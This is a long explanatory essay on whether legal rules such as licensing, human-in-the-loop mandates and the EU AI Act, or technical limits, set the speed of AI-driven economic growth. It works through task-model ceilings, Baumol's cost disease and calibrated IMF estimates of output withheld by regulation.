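# Regulatory and technical limits on the speed of AI-driven economic growth

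## What counts as a regulatory limit and what counts as a technical one

Artificial intelligence can raise economic output by doing work that people now do, or by helping them do it faster. Economists and technologists disagree widely about how soon the effect will appear in national income. Part of the disagreement is about how good AI systems are and how quickly they improve. Much of the rest is about obstacles to using capable systems, some of which are legal. For example, a court may accept filings only from a licensed lawyer, and a government may block the sale of advanced chips to another country. The question is how much the speed of AI-driven growth depends on rules like these, and how much it depends on what AI can do.

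### Capability, diffusion and growth

Capability is what an AI system can do when given a task. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across people, firms and countries. Growth is the rise in an economy's output. The three can advance at very different speeds. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that four years ago AI models could hardly write one line of working code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI firms. This is evidence of capability, and of diffusion inside the few firms that build the technology, but we can infer very little from it about hospitals or railways.

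Economists mostly measure technology's contribution to growth using total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In the textbook version, output is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income (roughly a third) and A is TFP. Statisticians can't observe A directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income, and call the remainder TFP growth. If output grows 3% in a year while capital grows 3% and hours worked grow 1%, capital and labour account for about 1.7 points of growth and TFP for the other 1.3. The remainder includes the effects of new technology, but also changes in the quality of laws and management, and measurement error.

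Suppose a clinic has one doctor, who works eight hours a day. Each patient's report takes 24 minutes to write and six minutes to check and sign, so the doctor finishes 16 a day. The clinic then buys an AI system that drafts a report in seconds. The law still requires the doctor to check and sign each one, so output rises to 80 a day. The clinic has the same doctor and nearly the same equipment, so its TFP has risen almost fivefold. But AI systems that draft even faster add nothing, because the doctor still spends six minutes on each report.

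Economists call such a limit the binding constraint, meaning that removing it would raise output now, even if the other limits stayed in place. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, excerpts an essay in which Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so would gain little from hiring more pilots. The binding constraint can also change. If the clinic's scanner can handle only 50 patients a day, repealing the signature rule would not add any reports.

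(The clinic also got from 16 reports to 80 with the rule in force. A rule can bind today and still have let a large gain through first.)

### Three kinds of limit

A regulatory limit is a law, licence rule, court ruling or official restriction that stops, delays or raises the cost of a use of AI that would otherwise happen. A statute against something that no AI system can do, or that no firm wants to do, is therefore not yet a regulatory limit.

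A technical limit is something AI cannot do reliably or cheaply enough, or a shortage of the computing power, electricity or data it needs. AI's difficulty with open-ended research is a technical limit because no law prevents an AI agent from writing a good paper. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do AI research on their own.

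An organisational limit is a delay caused by conditions within a firm rather than by law or AI's abilities. The staff may lack the skills, the firm's data may be unusable by software, or nobody may have redesigned the workflow.

The US government draws nearly the same boundary. In its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which federal rules hinder AI and sorted the barriers into five groups. Four concern rules: requirements that assume a human operator but that agencies could apply flexibly, statutes that cannot accommodate AI without new legislation, rules whose application to AI is unclear, and rules aimed directly at AI. The fifth covers organisational barriers, such as an unprepared workforce.

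### Four ways a rule can act

The White House grouping is useful for deciding who should fix a rule. For understanding growth, it is more useful to look at how a rule affects a firm that wants to use AI. A rule can affect the firm in four ways, and better AI helps with some of them much more than others.

A rule can ban a use of AI outright. The science office gives the example of guidance that prevents federal workers from using AI on their work computers. While such a ban is in force and people obey it, the banned use produces nothing, however good the models get.

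Regulation can require a person to take part in a decision, as in the clinic. Better AI then increases output only until the person's hours become the limit. *Automation Rights* (Lobel 2024) argues that lawmakers' impulse to require a human in the loop gets stronger as the stakes rise, despite what Lobel considers significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transportation. If so, human-in-the-loop rules are most common for the decisions where a better answer is worth most.

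A rule can also raise the cost of a use without restricting who does it. Illinois, for instance, passed a law requiring independent audits of certain large AI developers. Such costs stop only the uses that were barely worthwhile, so they should slow growth less as AI becomes more useful. Procedures can add delay as well as expense. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) argues that accumulated rules and procedural uncertainty discourage experiments and delay new technology. It cites regulatory barriers to automated track inspection, which can make freight railways safer and more efficient.

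Finally, a rule can leave firms unsure what is allowed. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, complains that firms working across state lines face different definitions, obligations and enforcement standards, which raise compliance costs and create legal uncertainty. As an industry group, CCIA has an interest in that conclusion, and it gives no figure for the cost in its announcement. The mechanism is plausible, but it is the hardest of the four to see in data. If a firm shelves an AI project because its lawyers advised caution, there is no fine or court ruling to record, and in a survey the firm may look as if it was just slow.

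### Work that the law keeps for people

A reserved task is one that, by law, a person must perform, approve or answer for. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sorts the legal roles kept for people into five:

- Who may act. Many occupations require a government licence, and a machine cannot qualify for one. A federal court upheld North Carolina's restriction on drone operators, whose maps and models counted as unlicensed "surveying".
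- Who must be involved. US freight trains must carry two crew members, where European countries have gone down to one.
- Who decides. A doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarised all the evidence.
- Who controls the machine. Automated systems do much of the flying on a commercial aeroplane, which must still have a pilot and a copilot.
- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers certify regulatory filings, and broker-dealers must supervise trading algorithms.

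These roles take very different amounts of human time. An executive can certify a filing in an afternoon, while the second crew member is on the train for the whole trip. The number of rules that require a person is therefore a poor measure of how much output they hold back. Legislators are also adding more of these rules. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts, and by Rinehart's count, seven states in the past year passed laws requiring human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement.

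Rinehart puts the share of jobs whose holders need formal certification at around a fifth. Official figures agree. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 21.6% of US workers hold a licence, meaning a government agency's grant of legal authority to work in an occupation. Another 2.5% hold only a certification from a private body. The average hides a very uneven spread:

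| Occupation group | Share of workers with a licence, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 71.3% |
| Legal | 59.8% |
| Education, training and library | 48.3% |
| Business and financial operations | 17.3% |
| Office and administrative support | 8.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.4% |

A fifth of jobs need a licence, but AI can take over some of the work in them without any change in the law, because most licensed workers spend part of the day on tasks that anybody may do, such as scheduling or looking up records. Regulation can also protect jobs that need no licence, and the Rhode Island checkout rule is an example. Still, licensing can't be the main reason for slow adoption in offices and software teams, where the table shows that nine in ten workers have no licence.

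### How much new law there is

State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The number introduced was nearly double the 2024 total, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). By March 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced another 1,561, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026).

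These totals are often cited to show that regulation is smothering AI, but they are weak evidence for that claim. Of the 144 laws of 2025, 67 deal with deepfakes. Another 27 contain no mandate, and one of those loosens a limit by permitting tests of autonomous vehicles. A further 22 bind only public bodies. The remaining 28 place specific mandates on private companies that develop or deploy AI, which is about one law for every 43 bills introduced. MultiState found that most of the 28 are narrow, often concerning a single profession or use. A narrow law can still limit AI use significantly if it covers a large profession.

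Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 new state AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Brennen's centre at New York University counts more laws than MultiState does, with 159 for the whole of 2025. Colorado cut back its broad 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, but states also passed at least six new laws restricting health insurers' use of AI. A federal executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

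Older law probably matters more than AI-specific bills, though a count of those bills leaves it out. The Office of Science and Technology Policy observes that most federal regulatory regimes predate modern AI and assume that a human operates the system, makes the decision and is responsible for it.

### Where the line blurs

Suppose that one in twenty AI drafts in the clinic example contains a serious mistake. The delay while a doctor checks them is then a technical limit, even though the law requires the doctor's signature. A sensible clinic would pay a doctor to check the drafts anyway, so repealing the rule would not remove the delay.

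Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that diffusion lags behind invention largely for safety reasons. It discusses a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic that failed in hospitals.

Two thought experiments help to classify a limit as regulatory or technical. The first removes the rule while holding AI fixed, and the second improves AI while holding the rule fixed. If output rises only in the first, that points to a regulatory limit; if it rises only in the second, that points to a technical one. Output may also rise in neither, and this may be quite common. Suppose a clinic uses AI to write drafts, one in twenty is bad, and the law requires a doctor to sign each one. Removing the signature rule adds nothing because the clinic still needs the doctor to check the drafts. Perfecting the drafts adds nothing either,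 because the law still requires the signature. The doctor saves time only if both changes are made. In such cases there is no correct figure for the share of the delay caused by the law, and any study that reports one has assumed which limit would be removed first.

A shortage can also have a legal cause. If a laboratory can't get enough advanced chips because an export control prevents their sale, the limit is regulatory, even though it looks technical, because the laboratory would otherwise use the chips. The same applies to data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Brennen reports that dozens of US cities have paused data-centre construction and a handful have banned it permanently. To an AI company, the effect would be scarce or expensive computing power, with no obvious link to a council vote.

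Legal and organisational limits can also be hard to separate. The Office of Science and Technology Policy notes that some agencies don't waive ill-fitting rules because they don't know they can. In these cases a rule stops the project, but an official who knew about the power to waive it would have let the project through.

### What different people expect to set the pace

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, imagined in a newspaper article a world where everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. Rinehart questions what good that would do when a human lawyer has to file the motion. Rinehart also thinks people in technology wrongly assume that intelligence is the binding constraint in the rest of the economy, when a lawyer's advantage comes mostly from knowing how to work with procedures and institutions. The first argument is much stronger, because AI might well learn procedure but cannot get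 a licence until somebody changes the law.

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado argues more broadly that obstacles in the big sectors have held back US productivity. TFP growth has been dismal apart from a period between 1995 and 2005, even though computers, the internet and smartphones changed how everyone works. Land-use policy drives the cost of housing in major cities. Energy projects face years of permits, opposition and lawsuits. Transport is constrained by crew rules and a 50-year ban on supersonic flight over land. In medicine, the cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 per patient to $500,000, which Dourado blames mainly on the industry's own dysfunction. AI removes none of these obstacles. The only industry it is sure to disrupt is media, which anyone can enter and which makes up perhaps 2% of world output. If AI doubled the value of everything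 the media industry makes, at no extra cost, the world economy would see a one-time gain of about 2%.

Most of Dourado's obstacles are not rules about AI. A zoning code doesn't stop an architect from using AI to design a block of flats; it stops the block of flats. That makes the argument harder to answer, since a government could repeal every AI law it has and leave these sectors where they were. Its weak point is the leap from the past to the future. That computers failed to shift these sectors is decent evidence about tools that help people work, and weaker evidence about systems that might do most of the work themselves. Dourado admits to having bad form as a prophet, having watched a jerky online clip as a teenager and concluded that internet video would never work. (Dourado adds that a prediction that online video would do nothing for economic growth would have been right.)

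Kapoor and colleagues consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but hold that "the speed of human and organizational change" will set the pace of its effects. They see regulation as one bottleneck among several, along with professional norms, inertia and political resistance. They also criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking whether it can be eased. If clinical trials slow new drugs, for example, they think the next step is to find out whether testing can be made faster. They cite bans on AI legal advice as a case where protecting the status quo hinders progress.

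The view they call technological determinism is that superintelligence will sweep such bottlenecks aside, and they attribute it to many heads of AI companies, linking to an essay of Amodei's. Amodei's more recent writing fits the label badly. It predicts extremely rapid growth if AI comes to do most cognitive tasks far better than people, and it also warns that AI will "jam or overload" the system for approving drugs, where a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through. For AI's uses in fields such as medicine, Amodei worries more about regulators slowing progress than about their missing a danger. (For the most powerful AI models themselves, Amodei wants more regulation, including a government power to block their release.)

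Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take the determinist position without such reservations in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to speed up the automation of work. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers "only delay the inevitable". They argue that countries that refuse AI will fall far behind, so they won't refuse it for long. The obvious counterexample is nuclear power, which regulation nearly ended in the United States. They reply that nuclear power had cheap substitutes in coal and gas, while nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them despite every effort at control. Erdil and Besiroglu had already compared AI to nuclear proliferation in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023).

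This argument is about the long-run outcome. On timing, Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and one of their examples, the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, took about five years to collapse. They don't estimate how long the rules on doctors, lawyers or train crews might hold. If those rules last twenty years, Dourado and Barnett's group could both be right.

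## Growth models: what happens when some work stays with people

If the rules on doctors, lawyers and train crews do last twenty years, their cost will depend on how well the rest of the economy can function without more of that work. Growth theorists' standard tool for estimating this is the task model. They designed it to study automation in general, but it treats tasks that rules reserve for people the same as tasks that machines can't do.

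### The task model

The model treats a country's output as a combination of many tasks, such as sowing a field, writing code or signing a diagnosis. People or machines perform each one. In the simplest version, where all tasks matter equally, output is

Y = [average of x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here x is the amount of a task that the economy performs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the exponent on x is negative. A task that machines perform in vast amounts then adds almost nothing to the average, so the scarce tasks largely determine it. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these scarce tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Output stays finite because of them, even if the supply of every other task is infinite.

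The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5. The formula then becomes Y = 1 / (average of 1/x), which also gives a driver's average speed over a route divided into equal stretches. A driver who could cover four out of five stretches instantly would still have to drive the fifth, so the trip would take a fifth of the usual time.

Suppose the economy starts with one unit of every task, so that Y = 1. AI then increases the output of 80% of the tasks while people carry on with the other 20% as before. A tenfold increase raises total output to 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6. A hundredfold increase raises it to 4.8 and a thousandfold increase to 4.98, but no increase can raise it above 5.

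### Baumol's cost disease

Spending also shifts toward the human tasks, because everything else becomes so cheap. In the example, their share of all spending rises from 20% to 71% after the tenfold increase and to 96% after the hundredfold increase. From then on, the economy grows barely faster than people's output of those tasks.

Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slower sectors grow. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* uses clothing as an example: when families owned one or two changes of clothes, cheaper cloth led them to buy a lot more of it. Once their closets were full, they spent a smaller share of their income on clothes and put the savings into health care, education and recreation. *Artificial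 Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, builds Baumol's observation into the task model and concludes that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Their version also explains how growth could stay so steady through two centuries of automation. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output can grow at a constant rate, and workers can keep earning about two-thirds of all income from fewer and fewer tasks.

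The history of computing fits a σ below 1. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share would have kept growing as its price fell.

### How high output can go

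To find the ceiling for any σ below 1, let AI supply every task for free except a share s, which people keep. Infinity raised to a negative power is zero, so the free tasks drop out of the average. The human tasks, still at one unit each, contribute s. Output therefore rises to

s^(σ/(σ−1))

times its starting level. This assumes that the people whose tasks AI took over do nothing else. Suppose instead that they all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. Each remaining task then has 1/s times as many workers, which multiplies output by a further 1/s, and the ceiling becomes

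s^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5 and s = 0.20, output can rise to 5 times its starting level if workers stay put and 25 times if they move. (The clinic with one doctor is the extreme case, σ = 0, because every report needs exactly one draft and one signature. Checking and signing took a fifth of the doctor's time, so output rose by a factor of 1/0.2, or five, once AI wrote the drafts.)

The 20% can be divided by cause. Law alone keeps 5% of all tasks with people, technical limits alone keep 10%, and both apply to the remaining 5%. Repealing the law therefore frees only 5% of tasks, and s falls to 15%. Solving the technical problems instead frees 10%, and s falls to 10%. Doing both frees all 20%, so the economy no longer needs people for any task and the ceiling disappears.

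| What changes | Share s left to people | Ceiling at σ = 0.5: workers stay / move | Ceiling at σ = 0.3: workers stay / move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20% | 5 / 25 | 2.0 / 10 |
| Law lifted | 15% | 6.7 / 44 | 2.3 / 15 |
| Technical problems solved | 10% | 10 / 100 | 2.7 / 27 |
| Both | 0% | none | none |

These shares are invented for illustration. The 20% does not represent the fifth of US workers who hold licences, since those workers also do tasks that need no licence. The ceilings are the levels that output would approach if AI were free and unlimited. They are not forecasts, and they don't indicate when output would get close to those levels.

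The table can't show how much of the shortfall is due to the law, and this is true even when AI's productivity is finite. If AI is 100 times as productive as people on the tasks it takes over, σ is 0.5 and workers stay put, output is 4.8 times its old level with all the limits in place, 6.3 times with the legal limits lifted, 9.2 times with the technical problems solved, and 100 times with both changes. Lifting the legal limits therefore adds 1.5 times the old level of output if it happens first and 91 times if it happens last. Solving the technical problems adds 4.4 times the old level if it happens first and 94 times if it happens last. The separate contributions don't add up to the total gain because most of the gain comes only when both limits are gone. The formula also doesn't depend on why a task is in s, so a task has the same effect on output whether it stays with people because of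 a licensing statute, a clumsy robot or a customer who insists on a human waiter.

Licensing also affects which of the two ceilings applies, because a clerk whose job AI has taken can't start signing diagnoses. In the example, letting every displaced worker into the remaining tasks raises the ceiling from 5 to 25, while abolishing the reservations raises it only to 6.7. The comparison overstates the benefit of open entry, since it assumes that the clerk would do the doctor's job as well as the doctor does. Still, rules on who may enter a profession could matter as much as limits on the use of AI.

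### How weak the weak links are

As the table shows, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the ceilings by more than half. In their review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of how easily firms swap capital for labour, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. They calculate that output would rise a hundredfold if a tenth of tasks were left to people, σ were 0.5 and workers were free to move. Values of σ below about a third could prevent a massive rise, but they think such values may be outside the plausible range.

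Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat all of these as upper limits on σ, because when labour is expensive, firms also change which tasks they give to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. This seems right, and it makes Erdil and Besiroglu's range appear too high.

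Part of the disagreement is about whether workers can move to other tasks, not about σ. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth. That calculation assumes all other work stays the same. If workers can move to the tasks that stay human, output can rise 27-fold even when σ = 0.3 and a tenth of tasks stay human.

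### How fast the economy gets there

An economy could reach a ceiling of 25 times its starting output at almost any speed. It would take about twelve years at 30% annual growth and about 160 years at 2%. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* identifies regulation as a significant barrier to AI, but finds that partial automation could bring decades of double-digit growth before the remaining tasks slow it.

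For the path to the ceiling, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation helps produce new ideas, and the ideas lead to more automation. On the slow path, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend. On the fast path, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. These numbers are preliminary and still changing. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, incomes on the slow path were 19% above trend in 2060. In the slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), they are 15% above trend, and growth on the fast path reaches 13% by about 2040.

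Both runs include a variant in which 3% of tasks always stay with people. On the slow path, this limit makes no visible difference for 75 years. On the fast path, income goes to infinity before 2060 without the limit, but with it growth eventually sinks towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. A law that permanently reserved 3% of tasks for people would have the same effect, so it would reduce income very little if AI turned out to be ordinary, but enormously if it didn't.

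The historical half of the paper gives another reason to take reserved tasks seriously. Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while the machines doing them kept improving. They estimate that at least 87% of the growth in business TFP up to 2023 would not have happened, or 57% if σ is as low as 0.1. Most growth came from giving machines new tasks, which is what reserving tasks for people prevents. The main weakness is the data on how many tasks machines took over each year, which came from ChatGPT's research tool. If the true rate was half of what the tool reported, the estimated lead of machine improvement over human improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the result mostly disappears.

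In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) responds to the January draft by arguing that its model has nothing particularly "AI" about it. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where it is most profitable. The model has only one kind of idea, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. It also has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, and its settings come from decades of data that contain hardly any AI of the present kind. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

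These are good objections to a forecast of technical limits, but most of them are weaker when the limit is a law. Research aimed at a bottleneck, for example, can't give a machine a medical licence. Coey's suggestion that people and machines might do the bottleneck tasks together still applies. If better software cuts the time a doctor needs to check a report from six minutes to two, the clinic can produce three times as many reports without any change to the signature rule.

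Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) goes further than Coey and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, and that robots will match people at general physical work around 2030. If the weak links no longer involve human labour, the conclusion about σ is largely correct. But tasks reserved for people would still involve human labour in 2030, however good the robots were.

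### Regulation against explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% a year above its previous peak, about ten times the usual rate. They estimate a roughly 50% chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century, and they examine regulation as one of the main objections.

Regulation might succeed in slowing AI because training a leading model takes huge amounts of data and computing power, and data centers are hard to hide. Governments could restrict the largest training runs. Courts could read copyright law broadly enough to cut off the data or make AI unprofitable. Lawmakers could bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a person supervises it, which would create an artificial bottleneck. A visible disaster involving AI might frighten people into doing all of this.

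Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, though they accept that it may delay it. They expect governments to want the wealth and the military advantage, and enforcement to get harder as training gets cheaper. They cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a model that needs enough computing power to be restricted today would need between a thirteenth and a hundredth as much in five years. They give the example of England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally, until the government gave up.

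The argument about falling costs is strong against limits on training but weak against reserved tasks. Cheaper training doesn't help an AI system file a motion, because the court can see who is filing. Factory owners in Belgium could use smuggled English looms, but a valid court judgment can't be obtained by smuggling. Only the argument from incentives still applies to reserved tasks, and it depends on who holds political power. *Anti-automation policy as a bottleneck to economic growth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that well-connected professions may keep their jobs by law while weaker groups lose theirs. If the protected jobs are the bottlenecks, a country could end up with mass unemployment and no economic boom to pay for a basic income.

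The post also includes the best reply to its argument, from Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy helped start the debate. He argues that it would be enough for one country to remove its bottlenecks. That holds for world output, but a boom in one country does little for people elsewhere who can't move there, trade with it or tax it. Much reserved work, such as a court hearing or a physical examination, also has to take place where the client lives.

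The economist Samuel Hammond thinks the growth theory itself is flawed. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he points out that once AI can replace workers, the central model reduces to Y = A × K^β, where K includes both machines and AI workers and the economy can build more of either. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Economists call this a knife-edge assumption because diminishing returns make growth fade if β is slightly below 1, while output accelerates toward infinity if β is slightly above 1.

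Erdil and Besiroglu had already answered this by noting that more output also pays for more research, which raises A. They use an estimate that 1% more research effort eventually raises A by about 0.32%, so growth still explodes with β as low as 0.68. Hammond expects the 0.32 to fall towards zero if the supply of AI researchers is unlimited. Hammond also thinks demand is limited by the time people have to use what they buy, since even a rich car collector has only 24 hours a day to drive.

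Hammond's last objection is that existing institutions can't handle growth fast enough to break through regulatory bottlenecks. Such growth would mean massive violations of property rights and something like a change of regime. China's growth of 10% a year is a poor precedent, in Hammond's view, because it started from a much lower base. The objection is a problem for any argument from incentives alone, because the larger the potential gains, the more rules have to give way at once. But Hammond doesn't estimate how much growth institutions could take, and expects AI to bring a temporary speed-up that could be "quite dramatic". The objection therefore counts against growth of 30% a year but has little bearing on 5% or 10%.

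### Models without the law

An obvious next step would be to add actual rules to a growth model. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, is one of the most detailed attempts to trace the path from spending on computing power to automation and then to output. Users can assume that displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or that they all leave the labour force, the same two extremes as in the ceilings above. But the model has no rules that reserve occupations such as lawyer or judge for people, so its forecasts assume that AI is allowed to do any work it can do. *GATE* lists such rules as a possible addition to future releases.

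No growth model published in 2026 seems to have filled the gap. Jones and Tonetti include a share of tasks that machines never take over, but their examples are tasks like calming a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building. (Rinehart lists electricians among the licensed trades, so rewiring may be both reserved and beyond AI.) *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closest by making human checking the last weak link. Even when AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people must oversee holds back the rest. But the need for checking is economic rather than legal, because unchecked AI work in the model does damage, part of which falls on the wider economy instead of the firm using the AI. A ceiling set by 1% of tasks is also very high, at 100 times current output if σ is 0.5 and no one changes jobs. An IMF paper on the UK (2026) names regulation as one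 of five conditions for gains from AI and uses a calibrated model of technology adoption.

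## Calibrated estimates: how much output regulation withholds

The UK paper is one of two International Monetary Fund (IMF) studies that estimate how much output regulation withholds. The other covers 31 European countries. Both use calibrated models, in which the economists chose the values in their equations from outside evidence, or by assumption where there was none. Both also build on work by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist whose *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) contains one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on productivity.

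### Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu multiplies three numbers:

gain in TFP = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI pays × cost saving on each

*Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives values for the United States. AI can do 19.9% of tasks, weighted by wages, and using it is profitable in 23% of those. Where it is profitable, it cuts labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of output, so total costs fall by about 15%. Multiplying 19.9%, 23% and 15% gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

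The 23% comes from a study of computer vision. Its authors estimated what it would cost a firm to build and run its own vision system, typically two to three million dollars, and found that this would be profitable for 23% of the tasks such a system could do. Acemoglu applied the figure to AI in general. The 27% comes from experiments published in 2023. Customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour, and office workers with ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40% faster. The average of those two results is 27%. (The IMF papers also cite a third experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant built a web server 56% faster. Including it would raise the average to about 37%.)

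The multiplication rests on Hulten's theorem. If an economy spends 5% of its income on some set of tasks and those tasks become 15% cheaper, it can produce about 0.75% more in total. The theorem holds for small changes, where the elasticity of substitution, which set the ceilings in the growth models, does not affect the result. The formula also leaves out new industries and faster science.

Acemoglu's formula understates how much output legal limits withhold when AI makes tasks much more productive, because it gives the small-change answer however large the change is. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, AI took over 80% of tasks and only the law kept people doing another 5%. If AI made its tasks just 1% more productive, lifting the legal limits would raise the total gain by about 6%, because AI would be improving 85% of tasks instead of 80%. If AI made them 100 times as productive, lifting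 the same limits would raise the gain by about 39%.

The answer also depends heavily on the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year and reached a very different conclusion. Misch and colleagues put the difference at up to tenfold. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same formula with inputs from more recent studies of which tasks AI can do and how much it saves firms.

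Acemoglu also allowed for a technical limit, separate from any legal one. Some tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, are hard for AI to learn, so he assumed that AI would save only 7% of labour costs on them. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on AI governance that has since been revised, this assumption lowered the forecast in his April 2024 draft from 0.71% to about 0.55%, a cut of more than a fifth.

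Acemoglu has since changed his view of the technology. MIT News quotes him telling the *Washington Post* that AI accelerated around the start of 2026, with AI agents much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites an October 2026 interview in which he acknowledged that agents had arrived sooner than he expected, but maintained that adoption in production was still slow.

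### Europe with exposure cut in half

Misch and colleagues apply the formula to the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and the UK, changing two of the inputs. For exposure, they prefer a measure that counts a task if AI could at least halve the time it takes. For the adoption rate, they found that wages were the only robust predictor of where European firms already use AI. US wages are about 50% higher than European ones, so Misch and colleagues lower the average adoption rate from 23% to 18%. Country rates range from 8% in Bulgaria, where wages are low, to 29% in Switzerland.

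Their preferred estimate is a TFP gain of about 1.1% over five years. They chose five years instead of Acemoglu's ten because AI's abilities and costs are unlikely to stay constant for a decade. Luxembourg gains 2%, more than four times as much as Romania. The uncertainty is large. Across their 44 scenarios, Norway's gain ranges from nearly nothing in the most cautious to 5.1% in the most optimistic.

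The 1.1% assumes that no rule gets in the way. Misch and colleagues then look at three sets of rules:

- Occupational licensing. They match the European Commission's list of regulated professions to standard job categories. In Czechia the rules reach 32% of the categories, and in Bulgaria 7%. The list has gaps (in some countries it omits airline pilots), so they think it understates regulation.
- The EU AI Act. They assume that it discourages AI in two places: the tasks that Acemoglu calls hard, because the Act puts extra requirements on the most powerful models, and jobs that involve uses the Act calls high-risk, such as controlling immigration or deciding who gets access to training. They treat the Act as fully in effect, although when they wrote, most of its high-risk provisions were not due to apply until August 2026.
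- Data privacy law. They assume that it discourages AI in finance, health care, and information and communication.

If regulation halves AI exposure wherever it applies, licensing and the AI Act each lower Europe's gain from AI by about 15%, and privacy law lowers it by 10%. Together they lower it by well over 30%, which is less than the sum because some jobs fall under several rules.

The halving is an assumption. Misch and colleagues write that they do not know how much the rules hold AI back, and that they chose 50% "for illustrative purposes", as a midpoint between no effect and a total block. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate how restrictive the rules are.

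The estimates show how much of AI's potential gain lies in the areas the rules cover. The formula is proportional, so if halving AI use in licensed occupations reduces the gain by 15%, those occupations must account for about 30% of it. Work under the AI Act also accounts for about 30%, and the three sectors with sensitive data account for about 20%. These shares are the most that each set of rules could take away if it stopped AI use completely. If licensing reduced AI use in licensed occupations by a tenth, the gain would fall by 3%.

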